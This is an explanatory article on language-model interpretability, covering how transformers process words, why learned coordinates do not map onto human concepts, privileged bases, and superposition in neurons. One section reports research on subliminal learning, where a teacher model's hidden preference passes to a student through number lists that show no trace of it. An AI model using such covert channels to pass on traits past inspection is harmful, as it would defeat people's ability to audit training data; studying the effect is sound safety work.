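# Why the learned parameters of language models do not map onto human concepts, and what interpretability research can do about it

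## What does it mean to say that a model has a "pet-ness" direction?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models are neural networks, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. A neural network does long chains of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. Engineers choose the layout of that arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets the values in it, starting from random ones and adjusting them until the network predicts text well. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to work out what those values encode.

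Interpretability findings are often reported to the public as "the model has a direction for truthfulness", or for French, or for being a pet. The phrase can mean several things, some much stronger claims than others, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer processes a word.

### One word's path through a transformer

Suppose the input is "The dog chased the". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* describes the embeddings as "basically a massive lookup table", with a separate learned entry for each of 50,000 tokens. Each entry has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's older GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*. Such a list is a vector,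 which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.

From here on, the model keeps one vector at every token position, and these running vectors make up the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block.

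Attention moves information between positions. At each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream. At the final "the" of the example, attention can bring in material from "dog" and "chased". Without it, the model would have to predict the next word from little more than "the". Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers and so can only guess the next token from the current one. Such a model can predict "Obama" after "Barack", but not much else.

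The feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. A neuron has a single activation on a given input and a fixed output vector, which is a column of the second matrix. The block multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds the products to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 that adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

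If h stands for the vectors in the stream, one layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

These equations come from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, and they leave out a rescaling step. Because every step is an addition, the vector that comes out of the last layer equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. This lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed.

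In the last step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. It has another vector for each token, and it takes the dot product of that vector with the final vector at the last position, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher dot product means a higher score. A standard function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and "cat" presumably gets a higher probability than "Tuesday".

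### Parameters and activations

Popular accounts often confuse a model's parameters with its activations. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets: the embedding table, the matrices in each layer, and the vectors that produce the scores. They stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, and they change from one input to the next. For example, the embedding of "dog" is a row of parameters and is identical in every sentence, but the vector at the position of "dog" ten layers later is an activation, and it will differ between "the dog barked" and "the hot dog stand".

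Training changes only the parameters, of which a large model has billions or even trillions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the model predicts the next word trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer slightly more likely. Nobody tells the algorithm what any parameter should represent. The article concludes that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation," even though researchers can read every parameter, record every activation, and change either, which is more access than any neuroscientist has to a brain.

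### An invented table

People usually explain embeddings by inventing small ones. For example, each animal could have two numbers, the first for how much it is a pet and the second for its size.

| | pet-ness | size |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| wolf | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The dot product of the two rows is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29. It is a rough measure of how alike the animals are, but it also grows with the vectors' lengths. Wolf's dot product with itself is only 0.26, so by this measure a wolf is more like a dog than like itself. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for any vector with itself and about 0.58 for dog and wolf.

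Reading off pet-ness is also a dot product. The vector (1, 0) points along the pet-ness axis, and its dot product is 0.9 with dog and 0.1 with wolf. A vector used to measure other vectors in this way is called a direction, and the set of axes in which the coordinates are written is called the basis. A direction does not have to lie along an axis. For example, (0.8, −0.6) points towards small pets, although the table has no column for them, and its dot product is 0.48 with dog and −0.22 with wolf.

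The table is made up, and no trained model comes with labelled columns. Researchers once built embeddings roughly like this by hand. In Quanta Magazine's account, Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models at Brown University and Google DeepMind, compares the old method to a game of 20 Questions. Researchers picked features that people find useful and scored every word on each, so that "dog" came out high on "furry" and low on "metallic". Pavlick says of the embeddings that a network learns for itself, "It seems to be a grab bag of stuff." Dog and cat still end up closer together than dog and chair, because the words appear in similar contexts, but the individual coordinates have no labels.

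### King, man, woman, queen

The most famous support for the idea that a property might have a direction, even though the columns have no labels, is a piece of arithmetic published well before transformers. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on a simple task. One of their designs took a word and predicted the words up to ten places on either side, which produced a vector for every word as a by-product. They repeated a finding from earlier work that if you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word vector is that of "queen". The same step from male to female seemed to lead from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen", although nobody had put gender into the vectors.

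The arithmetic worked less reliably on a large test than in the example. Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar. At 640 dimensions, the design that did best on meaning got 55 percent of those questions right and 59 percent of the grammar questions. Even synonyms counted as errors, but the search for the nearest word skipped the words in the question, which made the test easier. Without that rule, king minus man plus woman could land nearest to "king".

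Later tests gave mixed results. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75 percent on one analogy test but fell below 30 percent on a larger one. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) judged the standard test flawed but still found, with better measures, that several popular sets of word vectors encode such regularities. Language models show the pattern too, but more weakly. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* averaged the difference between the embeddings of countries and their capitals, and this average accounted for about 19 percent of the variance in countries held out of the calculation, compared with 0.25 percent for a random vector. If word arithmetic worked cleanly, the figure would be close to 100 percent.

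The vectors discussed so far are the same in every sentence. Many researchers now go further and apply the idea to activations, which change with context and from layer to layer. Their claim that models represent features as directions in activation space is called the linear representation hypothesis.

### Stored, tracked, used

The claim that a model has a pet-ness direction might mean any of three things. It might mean that one stored number represents pet-ness, as in the left-hand column of the table. It might mean that a direction in activation space tracks pet-ness, so that pets score high along it and wild animals score low, regardless of what the individual coordinates represent. Or it might mean that the model uses the direction, so that its output about dogs and wolves depends on how far the activation points that way. The table does not distinguish these meanings, because its pet-ness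 column is both a stored number and a direction, and the table produces no text that could depend on either.

The claim that a single stored number represents pet-ness is the least plausible as a general account. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect pet-ness at a particular coordinate, such as 2,017. Neurons are more promising, but models may store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions (superposition), and researchers disagree about how interpretable single neurons are.

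Evidence that directions track properties is much easier to find, and the invented table has a real counterpart. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tested directions for size, danger, speed and other properties of things, including animals. The standard method for finding a danger direction takes a few words from one end of the scale (dangerous, deadly, threatening) and a few from the other (safe, harmless, calm), subtracts the vectors in pairs, and averages the differences. Each animal's danger score is the length of its vector's projection onto that average. With GloVe vectors, this method put 64 percent of pairs of items in the same order as human raters did, across all the properties tested. Random guessing gets about half, and ranking words by how common they are got 58 percent. When Erk and Apidianaki also used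 human ratings to fit the direction, the figure rose to 80 percent, and some odd results disappeared, such as exaggerated sizes for bees and ants.

So researchers can, more or less, find a "pet-ness" direction. But the better one came partly from the human ratings, and a researcher who searches a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions for a direction that matches people's opinions has a good chance of finding something. Erk and Apidianaki ask when such a direction reflects what the model "knows" and when it reflects noise in the tool.

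Whether the model uses a direction is a separate question that requires an intervention to answer. One kind is ablation, which means removing a component or direction and seeing what the model can no longer do. In the toy table, ablating pet-ness changes dog from (0.9, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). The other is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and seeing how the output changes. Adding (0.8, 0) to wolf gives (0.9, 0.5), a large pet. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used steering to strengthen a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

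Models do seem to track some properties without using them. The embeddings in *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* contain a direction for the number of characters in a token that a simple regression can recover. A reader of the post guessed that a small model, Pythia-70m, would need this direction to break lines of text at an even width, but when the reader removed it, almost nothing changed. The post's author replied that in another model, intervening on the same kind of direction had mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters. These are two informal experiments in a comment thread, but they show that finding a readable direction is not enough to tell whether a model uses it.

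Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap more carefully. They told Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual statements. They used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations, that could predict from the model's residual stream whether a statement was true. They then used a second network to break the activations into a sum of many learned directions, and ranked those directions by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. The top 100 directions on the two lists had 12 in common. Ablating directions that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Ablating the same number of directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating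 random ones flipped 1 percent.

The difference is clear, but it does not completely separate the directions a probe can read from those the model uses. The probe's private directions still had more effect than random ones, and when Tiwari and colleagues built the rankings on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12 percent against 8.5 percent. The experiment also covers only one model on one task.

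Interpretability researchers distinguish concepts from features. A concept here is a category or property that people use and can name, such as "pet". A feature is a property that the model represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues call something in activation space a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour associated with that concept. By that standard, a direction that separates dogs from wolves is only a candidate. To show that it is a feature, someone would have to ablate it and find, for example, that the model stops favouring "dog" over "wolf" after "I hired a pet sitter to feed my".

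Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt about what the direction means. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that pushes a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. Applying the vector more strongly produced a different behaviour, whereas doubling pet-ness in the toy table only gives more pet-ness.

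## What does training fix, and what does it leave arbitrary?

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts text. Many different sets of parameters produce the same predictions, so they get exactly the same score.

### The next-token loss

The score is called the loss. It is the average, over all positions in a text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next:

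L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and T is the number of positions. If the text reads "The dog chased the cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 20 percent, that position contributes −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It would contribute 0.69 at 50 percent and 0 at 100 percent.

To lower the loss, training computes its gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step the opposite way:

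θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for all the parameters and η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this on batch after batch of text.

L depends on the parameters only through the probabilities. No term in it compares a coordinate with a human concept, rewards a neuron for responding to just one thing, or penalises a layout that is hard to interpret. Many training runs add weight decay, a second term that pulls parameters towards zero, but this depends on their size, not on what they represent. Developers could add a term for interpretability, and a few researchers have tried, but ordinary training has none.

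Training still constrains what happens inside a model. To predict that "leash" is more likely in a story about a dog than in one about a wolf, the model's internal state must differ between the two stories. Having that difference lowers the loss, wherever it is in the model and whatever its format.

### Turning the axes

The invented table of animals shows how much freedom this leaves. Turning both vectors by 45 degrees replaces each pair (x, y) with ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2):

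| | pet-ness | size | first coordinate after turning | second coordinate after turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.354 | 0.919 |
| wolf | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.283 | 0.424 |

The dot product of the new vectors is 0.354 × (−0.283) + 0.919 × 0.424 = −0.10 + 0.39 = 0.29, the same as before. A rotation also preserves lengths, so the cosine similarity is still 0.58. But the first coordinate, which measured pet-ness before the rotation, is now pet-ness minus size, divided by √2, which is high for small pets and low for large wild animals.

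The rotated vectors still encode pet-ness. The direction that measured it, (1, 0), has rotated with them to (0.707, 0.707), and its dot product is still 0.9 with dog and 0.1 with wolf. A rotation changes the coordinates of vectors but preserves the dot product between every pair of them, which is the main reason interpretability researchers look for directions in the residual stream rather than meaningful coordinates.

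The same trick works on a whole transformer. A neuron reads the stream by taking the dot product of a vector of weights, w, with the stream's vector, x. Applying a rotation R to both vectors leaves the result unchanged, because (Rw)·(Rx) equals w·x. Rotating everything that writes to the stream by R turns x into Rx. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million independent angles, and each choice of angles gives a model with different parameters and identical output.

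Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They first replaced the model's normalisation step, which rescales the stream's vector before each block reads it, with a version that treats all directions alike. This did not hurt performance. They then multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation. The loss stayed at about 3.02, changing much less than it does when the same model is trained from different random starting values.

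### Shuffling and rescaling neurons

Neurons have a different kind of freedom. Leaving out a constant, a simple feed-forward block computes

Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

where w_j holds the weights with which neuron j reads the stream, b_j is an offset, σ is the nonlinear function, and a_j is the neuron's output vector. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so swapping neuron 5 with neuron 900, along with their weights, changes nothing. A layer of Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 14,336 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, can swap places too, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). A neuron's number is therefore about as informative as a locker number.

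The size of a neuron's activation can also be arbitrary. The ReLU, a common nonlinear function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that if σ is a ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's input weights w_j and bias b_j by any positive number and divide its output vector a_j by the same number without changing the function. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (3, 0) contributes (6, 0), as does one with an activation of 20 and an output vector of (0.3, 0). Weight decay narrows this choice by favouring the scaling with the smallest squared weights, but it has no effect on the order of the neurons or on rotations of the stream.

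In many current models, even the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. Each neuron in Mistral 7B multiplies two numbers read from the residual stream, one that passes through a nonlinear function and one that doesn't. Flipping the signs of the second number and of the neuron's output vector changes an activation of 5 to −5 but leaves the output the same.

### Where the freedom ends

Reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, but rotating them generally does, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have values (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.414, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotated layer computes a different function.

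Researchers call axes that the arithmetic singles out in this way a privileged basis. This gives them a reason to examine single neurons, which doesn't apply to single coordinates of the stream. A neuron may still not stand for anything a person could name.

By this reasoning the residual stream should have no privileged basis, but its coordinates are not all alike. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues counted between 20 and 60 such outliers in a typical layer, out of 1,280 coordinates. They also tested more generally whether features lie along random directions. If they did, the coordinates of an activation should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was much higher,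 but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

So something in training favours the coordinates in which engineers happen to store the numbers. The outliers were just as strong in the model whose normalisation treats all directions alike, so the cause is probably not the usual normalisation, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each one its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and the results are evidence against rounding errors as the cause. These models learned just as well, so transformers don't need whatever produces the outliers.

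Adam, the optimiser that most language models have been trained with, is a variant of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by a running record of how large that parameter's gradient has been. This makes the direction of its steps depend on the coordinates used to describe the parameters. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (1, 0.1). Ordinary gradient descent moves mostly along the first axis, but Adam's first step evens out the two sizes and moves along the diagonal, (1, 1). If the same problem is written in coordinates turned by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.636, 0.778), which Adam again evens out to (1, 1). Turned back to the original coordinates, that step is (1.414, 0), straight along the first axis.

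Elhage and colleagues did not firmly conclude that Adam was the cause, but later work has strengthened the case. The LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the contrast as an experiment in which one rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and undoes the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that two transformers that differ only by a rotation diverge from the first step under Adam. Muon, a newer optimiser, passes Singh's mathematical test for treating rotated problems alike. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, also attribute the uneven spread of language models' embeddings across directions to Adam's division by gradient size.

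A striking pattern in single coordinates may come from the optimiser and have little to do with language. But the optimiser's effect also means that the coordinates are not quite arbitrary, and they could in principle carry meaning that the rotation argument gives no reason to expect.

### Reading the signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), researchers at Amazon Web Services, argue that they do. *The Signs Were Always There* proposes a method called Bag of Dims, which treats each coordinate of the residual stream separately and uses only its sign. They tested it on four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

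The method first runs every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and records the sign of each coordinate. It then uses 175 concepts, such as animals, metals and emotions, with 50 hand-picked tokens for each. A coordinate scores well for a concept if its sign separates the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. For example, a coordinate that is positive for 90 percent of animal words and 40 percent of other tokens scores (1 + 0.9 − 0.4)/2 = 0.75, just enough to put it on the list for "animal". To classify a new token, the method counts how many coordinates on a concept's list have the expected sign.

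With this method, a random member of a concept outranked a random other token more than 99 percent of the time on all four models. The best single coordinate for a concept scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on average, while the best one for a random set of 50 tokens rarely scored above 0.65. The signs also change with context. The word "train" matched 93 percent of the vehicle signs in a sentence about the vehicle, but only 45 percent when the sentence used another sense of the word.

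In another test, Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every coordinate of the final vector with +1 or −1 and let the model score its vocabulary as usual. The full vector's top token was still among the top five in 56 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the model. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced this to zero. When they flipped a concept's signs near the end of a forward pass, the scores of the concept's words fell by 5 to 24 points in 18 of 20 cases. Flipping the same number of random coordinates lowered them by at most about 4. In untrained copies of three of the models, the method found almost none of the concepts.

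These controls show that the signs hold a lot of information, that training puts it there, and that the model's output depends on it, but not that the model's own axes are special. If a long vector's coordinates follow a bell curve, as they roughly do after a random rotation, then replacing each with its sign gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is about 0.80 (the square root of 2/π). Signs alone should therefore preserve much of a vector's direction in almost any basis, and shuffling them should destroy it in any basis. Words with similar vectors also tend to share signs whichever way the axes point. Nalagatla and colleagues don't report the decisive control, which would be to rotate the stream at random and run the whole procedure again.

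Even at face value, the result doesn't mean that a concept like "pet-ness" has its own coordinate. In the largest of the four models, a typical concept that the method found without labels involves 181 coordinates, and flipping coordinates had an effect only when a few hundred were flipped. In *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of the work, Nalagatla also compared layers and found that the coordinates listed for a concept at one layer overlapped with those at another no more than chance would predict. For example, coordinate 847 might help to mark animals at layer 24 and something unrelated at layer 8.

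### A fondness for wolves, passed on in numbers

If a number inside a network gets its meaning from the weights around it, then the same number should mean different things in different networks. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an example of a similar principle, which they named subliminal learning, in the numbers a model writes out rather than in its activations.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. Then they trained a second copy, the student, on these lists, without the instruction about the animal. They asked the student 50 questions like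 "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

Before training, 8.9 percent of the student model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, 50.4 percent did at the best setting. Preferences for cats, eagles and owls also transferred, but a preference for dolphins didn't. The effect mostly disappeared when Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…") that the student had been trained with, and mentions of wolves fell to 12.9 percent.

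Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models that started from different random values, and they gave a mathematical argument for why a shared start helps. If teacher and student begin with the same parameters, under certain conditions a gradient step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The student therefore picks up the change in the teacher's parameters, including parts that have nothing to do with numbers.

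In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model, that differed in their random starting values, the order of their training data, or both. The controls were students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

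| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting values only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row is far above chance, so a shared start is not strictly necessary, but very little transfers without it. Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model. In a second family of models, OLMo, same-model pairs again did best, with a median rise of 9.6 points, but sharing only the starting values was no better than sharing only the training data. When students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of its written numbers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs.

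Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

The numbers may pass on the teacher's preference for wolves partly through how often each one appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher produced each number, then drew new lists at random with the same frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier work on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the effect.

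Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a fairly consistent direction. When they removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the direction without giving the teacher any instruction, the numbers passed the preference on. The trained student's activations had also shifted in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behaviour.

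On this account, a push towards "wolf" also tilts the model's choice of digits, because the same weights process both. A student with those weights can reproduce the tilt by learning the push, which also makes it favour wolves. In a network with different weights, the same push is a different vector and tilts the digits differently. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding each model's own trait direction and measuring how well the model then predicted biased numbers. Qwen got better at predicting numbers from a biased Qwen, while OLMo, pushed towards the same traits, got worse at predicting them. A list of numbers can therefore carry a preference that no one could find by inspecting the list alone, and the same is true of parameters or activations taken out of their network.

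## Does one neuron stand for one concept?

Because neurons form a privileged basis, they are an obvious place to look for meaning in a language model. Training could in principle make each neuron respond to one concept, such as pets, and researchers would then only have to find out which concept each neuron responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, begins by describing an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. The paper then explains why training might favour a messier arrangement, and for several years most interpretability researchers assumed that it does. In October and November 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much closer to the ideal than almost anyone had thought.

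### Cat faces and car fronts

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. With image models, they can also create a synthetic picture of what the neuron responds to by starting from random pixels and adjusting them step by step to maximize its activation.

Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Neurons in its early layers responded to recognisable things such as curves, but neuron 55 in a later layer, 4e, responded strongly both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. From a high activation, an observer can conclude only that the picture contains a cat or a car. Researchers thought that people could make sense of only about 5 percent of the neurons in the last layer, according to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick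 Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone.

Language models seemed no better. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two audits from 2023. In the first, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the second, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, a language model wrote explanations of the neurons. By the most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of them were interpretable.

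### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for these results was superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes a list x of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

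Each column of W is the direction along which the network stores one feature. The transpose Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of h with the direction it used to store that feature. Training adjusts W and the offset vector b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible.

Suppose there are three features and h has only two dimensions. The three directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The dot product of any two is −0.5. With b set to zero, the network does the following.

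| Active features | h | Wᵀh | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly, because the ReLU turns the two false readings of −0.5 into zero. When two are active, they interfere, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the network outputs zero for each.

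Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. Say that each feature has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The squared error is then 0 when at most one feature is active, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, which averages out at

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features an axis each and drop the third. The network then does best by always outputting the dropped feature's average value, p, which gives a loss of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, the loss is 0.0099 from dropping one and about 0.00015 from superposition, some 65 times less. If each is active half of the time, superposition gives more than twice the loss of dropping one. The two losses are equal when p is exactly one third.

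So superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Most features a language model has to represent are sparse. For example, very little text is about the Gospel of John, and even less is about both the Gospel of John and password-cracking software. A real model also has much more room than the toy model. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the example, so a model can fit far more than 4,096 directions that barely interfere with each other.

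This arrangement depends on the ReLU, which sets negative readings to zero. Without it, even a single active feature would leave an error of −0.5 in each of the other two readings, and the network would perform better if it dropped a feature, however rare that feature was.

The toy example also shows how superposition would produce polysemantic units. The first number in h is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, which changes whenever any of the three features does. A researcher who examined only that number would see it respond to three unrelated things, as the Inception researchers seemed to have found with cats and cars.

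In the toy example we know the features in advance, but researchers who study a real model see only h, which many combinations of features could have produced. For example, h = (1, 0) could come from (1, 0, 0), which has one active feature, or from (2, 1, 1), which has three. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) explain in *From superposition to sparse codes* that if features are sparse enough, the mathematical theory of compressed sensing guarantees that finding the sparsest combination, the one with the fewest active features, recovers them. Sparse autoencoders are based on this idea. They are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

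Klindt and colleagues also tested whether a real network adds features roughly as the toy model does. They gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the model's activations for the first two pictures came close to its activations for the third, and this held across ten such examples. Adding the pictures' pixels did not give a similar match. This supports the view that features combine by addition, but it does not show that there are more features than dimensions.

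A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it, and gives three others. One is that the features are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons. In the table of dog and wolf, for example, each coordinate mixed pet-ness with size after a 45-degree rotation, even though the two dimensions had room for both features.

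### The classic examples, reread

Cammarata helped make the classic examples famous and now argues that they were mistakes. In the new interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. 高 describes how Cammarata's team came to this view. They distrusted the synthetic pictures because InceptionV1 was trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so a search for the highest possible activation tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responds to animals. The team made the search follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what pushed the neuron's activation lowest. V-shaped outlines, including a fox's pointed face, flames, and the jets of water from a fireboat, raised the activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

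The other example was the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found that InceptionV1's signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons and that later layers read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He says the supposed dog neurons respond to a symmetrical object facing the camera, and their signal goes on to the circuits for both cars and dogs. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has since published a circuit that stores a concept in unrelated neurons and reads it back out.

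In the last layer, almost nothing made sense. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which poor tools made look worse. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

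In a harsher version of this test, 高 reports, the team cut an early layer of InceptionV1 itself from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. According to Cammarata, all ten were interpretable, but each stood for a broader concept. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had detected curves at different angles.

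The experiment may be less decisive than it sounds. In the toy model that Elhage and colleagues described, superposition helps only when features are sparse. Curves and circles appear in a large share of photographs, so superposition is least useful in this kind of layer. There is also contrary evidence from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network computes, and people found them harder to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, though, so Cammarata could reply that its neurons are messy for the same architectural reasons.

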